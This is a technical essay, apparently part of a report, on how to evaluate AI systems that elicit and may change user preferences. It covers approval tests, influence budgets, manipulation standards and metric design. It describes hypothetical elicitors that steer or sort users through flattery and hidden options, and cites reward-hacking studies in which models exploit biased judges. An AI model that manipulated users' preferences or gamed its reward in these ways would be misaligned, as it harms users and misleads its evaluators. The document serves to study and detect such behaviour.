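Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total of the ratings that a person in state θ would give to everything that happens under policy π, and π₀ is inaction. A state is reachable if at least one policy could lead to it. If several policies pass, the system must choose one such that no other policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. The test compares totals only within each version, so it doesn't assume that a person's earlier and later ratings share a scale.

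In their example of a case where the test allows action, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who became a cook prefers cooking, the Taylor who became a teacher prefers teaching, and the undecided Taylor is happy with either. All three think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare, and the worked example shows why. Let p be the probability that a user gets A from the elicitor, and p₀ the probability that they get A without it. An A-user's expected utility is p and a B-user's is 1 − p. If the system could put this person in either state, both versions must approve, which requires

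p ≥ p₀ and 1 − p ≥ 1 − p₀

Both hold only if p = p₀, so an elicitor that satisfies both cannot change what anyone gets. Even the neutral elicitor fails, because if people would otherwise get A or B by coin toss, it raises an A-user's chance of getting A from 50% to 70%, which is worse by the preferences that person would have had as a B-user.

Kanwal and Tran's main objection is that inaction always passes the test, and they expect that the test would often recommend it in realistic settings. Carroll and colleagues concede that the test is conservative, but reply that if no action passes, the developer should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice about a system that might produce conspiracy theorists, but much less convincing for the neutral elicitor, which fails the test only because of people who will never exist.

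An evaluator could relax the test by counting only the versions that each user passes through. The neutral elicitor would then pass against the coin toss, because its users never change. The steering and informing elicitors would both fail, since all 48 people started as A-users and would have objected to getting B. A defender of the informing elicitor might say that the earlier versions don't count because they didn't know the refund terms. But if the evaluator excludes those versions, the 48 changes no longer count against the steering elicitor either.

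To apply the test, the evaluator needs a list of versions of the user and each version's rating of life with and without the elicitor. Control group members who still want A can rate what the steering elicitor does, and so can users it has converted to wanting B. This works only if different people can be in the same state. Carroll and colleagues also assume this when they describe how to learn the reachable states from a large and varied group.

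A developer can game the test by making the alternative worse. Suppose a shop removes its search page, so that people who don't use the elicitor get nothing, which is worth 0 to both versions. Any recommendation is now at least as good for everybody as having no system, so the steering elicitor passes. The evaluator should fix the baseline before the developer can redesign the product around it. Taylor's case has another loophole, because both careers pass and an assistant whose owner sells cookery courses can therefore recommend cooking to everyone in Taylor's position.

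### A limit on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran doubt that a system can avoid influencing its users, and they see preference change as natural. They worry about large or rapid change that comes mainly from the system. Their example is a recommender that shows ever shorter and more stimulating content because people enjoy it at the time, until its users lose interest in anything long. No single recommendation does much harm, so testing recommendations one at a time would miss the effect.

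Their answer is an *influence budget* on Δ(t), the user's distance from the baseline. A policy is acceptable only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is the total budget and δ is the limit for any single step. In the worked example, let Δ(t) be the share of B-users minus the 40% in the baseline. Both elicitors end up at 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. They may get there at different speeds, however, because a fact can change someone's mind in one message while flattery may need several. Suppose each conversation has four steps.

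| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum | Largest rise in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing, all at once | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Steering, a little at a time | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

A budget of B = 1.5 would permit the steering elicitor and forbid the informing one, which is the opposite of what most people would want.

The table also shows two problems with the formulas. First, a lasting change adds its full size to the sum at every step, so the sum eventually exceeds any fixed budget, and B is meaningful only for a stated period. Second, Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the user's current distance from the baseline, not how far they moved since the last step. With δ = 0.5, both elicitors pass even though one moved people four times as far in a single step. An evaluator who cares about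 speed should record the rise in Δ(t) from step to step, as in the last column.

Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ, the distance measure and the baseline open, and describe each as partly a value judgement. They also concede that comparing with no intervention is a poor standard when people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A strict budget could prevent legitimate changes.

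In the budget's defence, it is only one of the five constraints Kanwal and Tran propose, and another deals with false beliefs. A limit on total influence also helps when an assistant changes thousands of small preferences and nobody can examine each one. The budget would probably be more useful for deciding when to look more closely than for deciding whether a change is acceptable.

To apply a budget for preference change, the evaluator records preferences in the trial and control groups on several dates, along with the distance measure and the period. A developer can stay within the budget while using it to change the preferences that earn the most money, or can claim a new budget for each version of the product. The budget should therefore belong to the user and carry over from one release to the next.

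### How the change came about

The case for the informing elicitor is that it gave people a true and relevant reason, and they drew their own conclusion. Franklin and colleagues collect several standards for judging methods of influence. One is that people should be able to understand why they have a preference, which rules out subliminal techniques. Another, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that influence becomes manipulative when it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A third forbids *sludge*, meaning obstacles that benefit the designer and harm the user, such as a needlessly slow way to cancel. To assess an elicitor, an evaluator can turn these standards into questions about truthfulness, disclosure and refusal.

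Kanwal and Tran offer a formal test of truthfulness. For every factual belief b that feeds into a user's preferences, the expected error must not grow:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

When beliefs are expressed as probabilities, the error can be the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose users are initially 80% sure that A is refundable. It isn't, so their error is 0.8² = 0.64. After the informing elicitor tells them this, they are perhaps 5% sure, and their error falls to 0.0025. After the steering elicitor praises B, their error is still 0.64. Both elicitors pass, because an elicitor fails only if it makes beliefs less accurate. The steering elicitor would fail if its praise included a false claim, such as understating B's price. Kanwal and Tran apply the rule only to factual errors and advise caution where evidence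 is limited.

An elicitor can also mislead users with true statements by leaving out relevant facts. Suppose B takes three weeks to arrive and the informing elicitor doesn't mention it. The evaluator can measure the effect of this omission by giving both facts to a separate group of A-users. If only half of them switch, equivalent to 30 of the original 60, then about 18 of the 48 changes depend on the omission. The test requires a list of relevant facts from someone who doesn't work for the developer, because if the elicitor chose the list as well, it would never appear to have left anything out.

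Disclosure means telling users that the system may change what they want, and how. The steering elicitor could comply by adding "We feature B because our partners sell it" above the page that buries A. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because people can understand exactly how a technique works and still fall for it. Other philosophers think it does have to be hidden, so the notice would end it. Ashton and Franklin treat permission as the important difference between manipulation and self-development. If few users read the notice, it gives users little chance to grant or withhold permission, so the evaluator should ask them afterwards what they understood.

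The ability to refuse is easier to test by experiment than by inspection. Suppose an elicitor has a setting, hidden in a menu, that shows both options without comment, and 2% of users choose it. To test the developer's possible claim that the other 98% were content, the evaluator can put the setting on the first screen for a random subset of users. If 40% of them choose it, most of the people who would have refused never had a practical way to do so. A developer can still game this test by making the setting prominent but unpleasant to use, so the evaluator should also try the product with the setting on.

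The logs have to cover the page as well as the conversation. Kanwal and Tran model what the algorithm does separately from how the interface presents it, because designers and institutions control the presentation. In the steering elicitor's case, a language model might write the praise while a designer's layout makes A hard to find, and a transcript would contain only the praise.

A more basic objection is that standards like these assume everyone wants to change their mind calmly and for reasons. Franklin and colleagues note that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and conclude that even the conditions for an ideal decision depend on a person's meta-preferences. A user who wants a rousing speech from a fitness coach is not wronged by getting one. The evaluator can let users choose, in the early survey, which methods they accept. Accurate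 facts and a working way to refuse should probably stay compulsory, because without them choosing methods means little.

### Informing and steering compared

| Criterion | Informing | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes recorded beforehand | 3 of 48 changes unwelcome | 43 of 48 changes unwelcome |
| Approval by every version | Fails | Fails |
| Budget of 1.5 over four steps | 1.92, fails | 1.20, passes |
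| Error about the refund terms | Falls from 0.64 to 0.0025 | Stays at 0.64 |
| Disclosure and refusal | Gives its reason, and A stays easy to choose | Hides its reason, and A is hard to find |

Universal approval and the budget use only preference states and ratings, so neither gives a reason to prefer the informing elicitor. The two systems tied on universal approval, and they would also have tied on the budget if they had worked at the same speed. Only the early survey and the logs correctly rank the informing elicitor above the other system.

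The two can also conflict. Three of the informing elicitor's users did not want their preference to change even if they learned an important fact about A, perhaps out of loyalty to its maker. The elicitor told them about the refund terms anyway. Many evaluators would accept these three changes, though the users did not want them, because people who aren't told about refund terms find out when they need their money back. Five of the steering elicitor's users had agreed to its methods in advance. Whether that makes their changes acceptable depends on how well they understood what they were agreeing to and how strongly they had preferred A.

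These questions also apply to the neutral elicitor, even though it left everyone's preferences unchanged. If it had the information that A was not refundable, it withheld a fact that would have changed 48 people's minds, and 45 of them had said they would want such a fact to change their minds.

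## Choosing and combining the metrics

The table compares the main results of the worked example. Lower values are better for regret and entropy, and entropy is measured in bits. Endorsement is calculated as if nobody reverts. The last column gives the share of B-users minus the control group's 40%.

| Elicitor | Final regret | Initial regret | Entropy | Endorsement | Difference from control group |
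|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 78% | 0 |
| Steering | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 88% | 48 points |
| Informing | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 88% | 48 points |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Final regret, entropy and endorsement all rank the steering and sorting elicitors above the neutral one. The control-group difference flags the steering elicitor but gives the sorting elicitor the same perfect score as the neutral one. Only initial regret ranks the neutral elicitor above both of the others. An evaluator who followed the majority of the five metrics would release the sorting elicitor.

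No column separates the informing elicitor from the steering one, which still takes the conversation logs.

### What each metric costs

Posterior concentration is the easiest metric to obtain because the elicitor already computes the posterior. Measuring either kind of regret requires an independent survey. Measuring delayed endorsement requires a way to reach people who have stopped using the product, and a control group requires people who go without the product, which a company may see as lost business.

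The table below includes the number of users needed per group for an 80% chance of telling the steering elicitor from the neutral one. The regret and control-group figures assume the same survey errors as before. The endorsement figure assumes truthful answers and no reversion.

| Metric | What it needs | Delay | Users per group | Elicitor it favours | False alarm on the informing elicitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
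| Posterior concentration | The elicitor's logs and its model of how people answer | None | 12 | Steering | No |
| Final regret | A survey after the conversation | Same day | 123 | Steering | No |
| Initial regret | Surveys before the conversation | Same day | 199 | Neutral | Yes |
| Endorsement | Contact with past users | Weeks or months | 218 | Steering | No |
| Control-group difference | Similar people without the elicitor | Same day, or longer for lasting effects | 37 | Neutral | Yes |

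Entropy can separate the two systems with only 12 users per group, but it ranks them in the wrong order, and a larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in that ranking. If about 21% of converted users revert, the systems tie on endorsement, and no sample is large enough to separate them on that metric.

The two metrics that flag the steering elicitor also flag the informing one. An evaluator can't remove these false positives by adjusting a threshold, because a limit loose enough to pass the informing elicitor would also pass the steering one.

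### Metrics that fail together

Final regret and entropy share the weakness of rewarding an elicitor for making users predictable. Endorsement adds no independent evidence in this example because it equals 100% minus final regret when nobody reverts.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining several imperfect measures might produce a more robust one, partly by reducing variance, but leaves open how to combine them. Averaging cancels independent errors. It does little for final regret, entropy and endorsement here, because steering biases all three in the same direction.

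Initial regret and the control-group difference complement each other better. Suppose higher rents turn ten of the A-users into B-users shortly before they use the neutral elicitor. The neutral elicitor's initial regret rises from 0.22 to 0.28, although it changed nobody. The control group's rents rose too, so the control-group difference stays at zero. With the sorting elicitor, only initial regret of the two detects the changes.

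Delayed endorsement measures whether users mind what happened to them, which a control-group comparison can't. Repeating that comparison on the date of the endorsement survey helps explain a high endorsement score. If users who approve still differ from the control group, the change has lasted. If they no longer differ, they probably like the option for some other reason.

None of the five metrics measures how easily a user can change their mind later. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) propose measuring this with *barrier-to-exit*, the effort a user must make before the system recognises a changed preference. They estimated it from one user's film ratings by adding up the user's scores in each category between an unusually high point and an unusually low one. Their data didn't show what the system recommended, so the estimate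 reflects the user's behaviour more than the system's response to it. They also say it doesn't easily generalise across users.

An evaluator can test an elicitor more directly by feeding it contrary answers and counting how many it takes to change the recommendation. In the worked example, an "A" answer is seven times as likely from an A-user as from a B-user. If someone has answered "B" and then comes to want A, the neutral elicitor recommends A after one "A" answer, and the steering elicitor after two. The sorting elicitor assigns probability 1 to each person in its smaller group wanting B, so no number of answers will change its recommendation for them.

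### Separate limits instead of an average

A developer who wants a single number might put each of the five metrics on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and average them. The scaled values would be one minus each regret, the share of the starting entropy removed, the endorsement rate, and one minus the control-group difference. The sorting elicitor then averages 0.90, the neutral one 0.73 and the steering one 0.66. This average correctly ranks the steering elicitor last, but it puts the sorting elicitor well ahead of the other two. To rank the neutral elicitor first, the developer would have to give initial regret over four times the weight of each other metric, and someone who had never seen a sorting elicitor would have no reason to choose that weight.

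A separate limit on initial regret avoids this problem. If the limit is 0.05 above the current system's initial regret, the sorting elicitor fails, however well it does on the other metrics.

Technology companies already make release decisions in this way. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, where they work. A change passes only if it meets all four conditions:

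- At least one *success metric*, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
- Every *guardrail metric*, such as minutes of podcasts played, is significantly better than a preset limit on how much it may fall.
- No metric that the company monitors for harm, such as the share of users whose app crashes, is significantly worse.
- No *quality test* fails. One such test checks that the two groups have the planned relative sizes.

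The guardrail condition puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary test checks for significant harm, so a trial too small to detect any will pass. A guardrail test assumes the metric has fallen by the full margin unless the trial shows otherwise, so a trial that small will fail.

Each added guardrail makes it harder for a good system to pass. If a harmless system has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has a 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%, chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by reducing the allowed chance of missing a good result in each test. With G guardrails, they divide the overall allowance by G + 1. The significance level needs to be stricter for success metrics, where passing any one is enough, but not for guardrails, where a bad system has to pass all of them.

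For an elicitor, a sensible procedure would be:

1. Improve the questions using posterior concentration and final regret, on simulated users whose preferences are fixed, so that any real reduction in regret comes from learning. Check for overconfidence separately.
2. Write down the limits, the baseline, the survey dates and the list of facts that users ought to know, before anyone sees results from people.
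3. Have someone outside the development team run a randomised trial that compares groups, follows individuals and surveys users again later.
4. If the system breaches a limit, read the logs and test possible causes separately before deciding whether the change was helpful.

### A release decision in which the metrics disagree

Suppose a developer wants to replace the neutral elicitor, the current version of its product, with a candidate that tells users that A is not refundable but also praises B and makes A hard to find. The candidate turns 48 of the 60 A-users into B-users, so its row in the first table would match the steering elicitor's. The developer cites the improvements in final regret, entropy and endorsement, while a critic cites initial regret and the control-group difference.

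The evaluator had expected a dispute about refunds and planned two further groups. One reads the refund terms on a card and uses no elicitor. In that group, 36 of every 60 A-users switch to B. The other uses a version of the candidate that states the refund terms but doesn't praise B or hide A.

| Measure | Current version | Candidate | Refund terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final regret | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
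| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Initial regret | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Endorsement straight away | 78% | 88% | 85% |
| Endorsement once the effect of praise has faded | 78% | 76% | 85% |
| Share of B-users, compared with no elicitor | 0 | +48 points | +36 points |
| Share of B-users, compared with the card group | −36 points | +12 points | 0 |
| Regret by the preferences users would have after reading the card | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

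The written plan set four conditions. Final regret had to improve, and regret by informed preferences could not get worse. The share of B-users could be at most five points higher than in the card group, and endorsement after three months could be at most five points lower than for the current version. The plan treated initial regret as a reason to investigate but set no limit on it, because a relevant fact can raise it.

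The candidate exceeds the limit on the share of B-users by seven points, so the developer can't release it under the rule, though it meets every other condition. The version that only states the refund terms meets all four conditions and is the better choice, even though the candidate beats it on final regret, entropy and immediate endorsement. Keeping the current version would not be cautious, since it has the highest regret by informed preferences.

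The trial would have to be large. It would need about 495 people per group to detect the 12-point difference between the candidate and the card group. To show that the version with only the refund terms stays within five points of the card group, it would need about 2,530 per group at 80% power, or about 4,440 after correcting for having to meet all the conditions.

The decision also depends on what the card says. If the developer had written it and left out that B takes three weeks to arrive, the card group would have contained too many B-users and the candidate might have passed.

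### Testing the metrics on planted steering

When a set of metrics finds nothing wrong with an elicitor, the evaluator can't tell whether the elicitor is harmless or the metrics are insensitive. One way to find out is to build elicitors that steer in known ways and see whether the metrics catch them. The set should cover the tactics that defeat particular metrics:

- converting people to one option
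- sorting them in opposite directions
- coaching their answers without changing what they want
- steering them back before the survey
- moving them by a few points in each of several releases

The evaluation should also include elicitors that change people's minds only by telling them relevant facts, so that the evaluator can count false alarms. Whoever analyses the results should not know which elicitors are which.

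*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a language model that scored another model's answers during training. One bias favoured particular wording and another favoured answers that praised themselves. On both datasets, the trained model learned to exploit these biases. Its score from the biased judge kept rising while its score from an unbiased judge fell or levelled off. The trained models also got worse on tests close to their training task, but some barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. An evaluator who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem in those models.

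The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues can test for preference change because the researchers knew in advance where a recommender would gain from changing users' preferences. They trained a long-horizon recommender entirely on their fitted model of users, then scored it with the same model. Its total across the three measures was 7.17 under that model, but its true total was 3.36. A developer who trains and tests an elicitor on the same simulated users risks a similar overestimate.

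Even if the metrics catch all 20 planted elicitors, they could still miss up to about 14% of similar elicitors, at 95% confidence, and the test provides little evidence about tactics that nobody thought to plant. The metrics can also flag elicitors that don't steer. Suppose they catch 85% of steering elicitors and wrongly flag 10% of the others, and that 5% of the versions a company submits steer. Then more than two-thirds of flags would be false alarms, so evaluators should investigate a flagged version before concluding that it steers.

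Tests with people need care, because a planted elicitor that succeeds changes what someone wants. Evaluators can limit the harm by testing trivial preferences, such as phone wallpapers, getting consent beforehand and explaining the test afterwards. But people may give up a preference about wallpaper more easily than one about medical treatment, so the metrics could look more sensitive than they would be in a serious setting.

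### When a metric becomes a training target

A metric becomes a training target as soon as a developer uses it to adjust a system or to choose between versions. In the worked example, an elicitor that recommends A to everyone has a regret of 0.40, whether measured by initial or final preferences. Asking the question and following the answer lowers both to 0.22. No elicitor can do better with one question and fixed preferences, so any further fall in final regret must come from changing users' preferences. Early in training, final regret is therefore a fair guide to how much the elicitor has learned, but later it rewards the elicitor for changing what users want.

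Theorists describe this using Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Picking systems with a very high M means picking systems with a high G, a high ξ or both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes, which depend on how often G and ξ take extreme values. If extreme values of G are more common, optimising M remains useful. As extreme values of ξ become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds that the result can depend on how G and ξ are related. Steering is a bad case in this respect, because the changes that raise final satisfaction can be the same ones that lower value by initial preferences.

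*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can lead to an improvement if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but a developer still has to find them.

Recent experiments on language models show the same early gains and later losses. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language-model judge scored the answers against a *rubric*, or list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

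The stronger judge can be wrong, so the size of the gap between the judges means little. But Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. People evaluating elicitors can look for the same pattern by plotting initial regret against final regret throughout training.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found a similar divergence in counselling and creative writing. These experiments are evidence that training exploits flawed scores, but because none of them involved users whose preferences could change, they are only indirect evidence that training would teach an elicitor to steer users.

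#### Weighted sums

Developers often train on several measures at once by maximising a weighted sum:

maximise w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here each m is a measure and each w is its weight. A gain on one measure can then offset a loss on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this happens in medical advice. The researchers trained a small model on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Its coverage of such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

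The researchers identified the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Similarly, an elicitor trained on a sum of the five metrics could learn behavior that increases initial regret but raises the total through large gains in entropy and endorsement. Its developer can check for this by computing how much the total changes when a simulated B-user replaces an A-user.

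Rewards with equal weights can still have unequal influence on training. In a common training method, the system generates several answers, adds up each answer's rewards and learns from how the totals compare. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most dominates the training signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with that signal are about 0.20 and 0.98.

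Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. Training on the sum of the two raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model rewrote the sentence in easier English, with no Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. That figure rose to 68.8% when the researchers rescaled the rewards to vary equally before adding them. The plain sum did less damage with two other models, which still beat their untrained versions. Rescaling stops one measure from dominating the other, but because the rewards are still added, a gain on one can still offset a loss on the other.

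#### Limits inside training

The alternative is to maximise one measure while requiring a minimum on each of the others:

maximise m₁ subject to mⱼ ≥ bⱼ for every other measure j

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a mixed form in which some objectives have weights and others have minimum thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

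A developer can also limit how far training optimizes the target itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for this from earlier work. The developer first trains several systems too far on purpose, compares the proxy with a better measure, and notes where the better measure stops improving. The developer then trains later systems only up to the most conservative of those points. For an elicitor, the better measure could be initial regret in a small trial, though finding these points would expose some people to over-trained systems.

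The evidence for limits is encouraging but mixed. In the medical experiment, the researchers grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and the full method, which also rewrote the groups and added conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8. Both scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the groups' scores were still added together. Two alternatives did about as well as the full method: having the judge give one overall score for the whole list (36.7) and giving partial credit within groups (36.3). Cutting the length of answers by 42% barely helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore claims only that adding up separately scored criteria caused much of the damage, not that strict all-or-nothing conditions are best.

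Even a strict limit constrains only the quantity it measures. Training a system to keep the share of B-users within five points of the control group gives it no incentive to make the gap smaller than that, and the system could still act like the sorting elicitor.

#### Keeping some measures out of training

Yang and colleagues tried to make the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. On the scientific questions, this raised the stronger judge's late-training average by up to 7 points, with almost no change in the training score. That judge's score still declined, but more slowly, and ended at about 53% instead of 46%. An evaluator could do something similar by drawing a different set of survey questions for each version of an elicitor.

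Random omission works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria are near-duplicates and each is dropped independently half the time during training, all three are dropped at once only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved results further. Final regret, entropy and immediate endorsement would belong in one block, because if only one is dropped, the other two still reward predictable users.

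Including a small amount of reliable data in training can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to get a "yes" from its evaluator for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Unlike those problems, preference elicitation has no fixed correct answers, so the closest equivalent is a set of choices that users made before interacting with the elicitor. If the developer trains on those choices, whoever evaluates the elicitor needs to collect others for testing.

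The control-group and delayed measures are best kept out of training altogether. They can still become targets indirectly if the developer sees the results, changes the system and tries again. If a version that steers users has a 5% chance of passing each trial by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, count the failed ones in the final report, and use new users and new survey questions each time.
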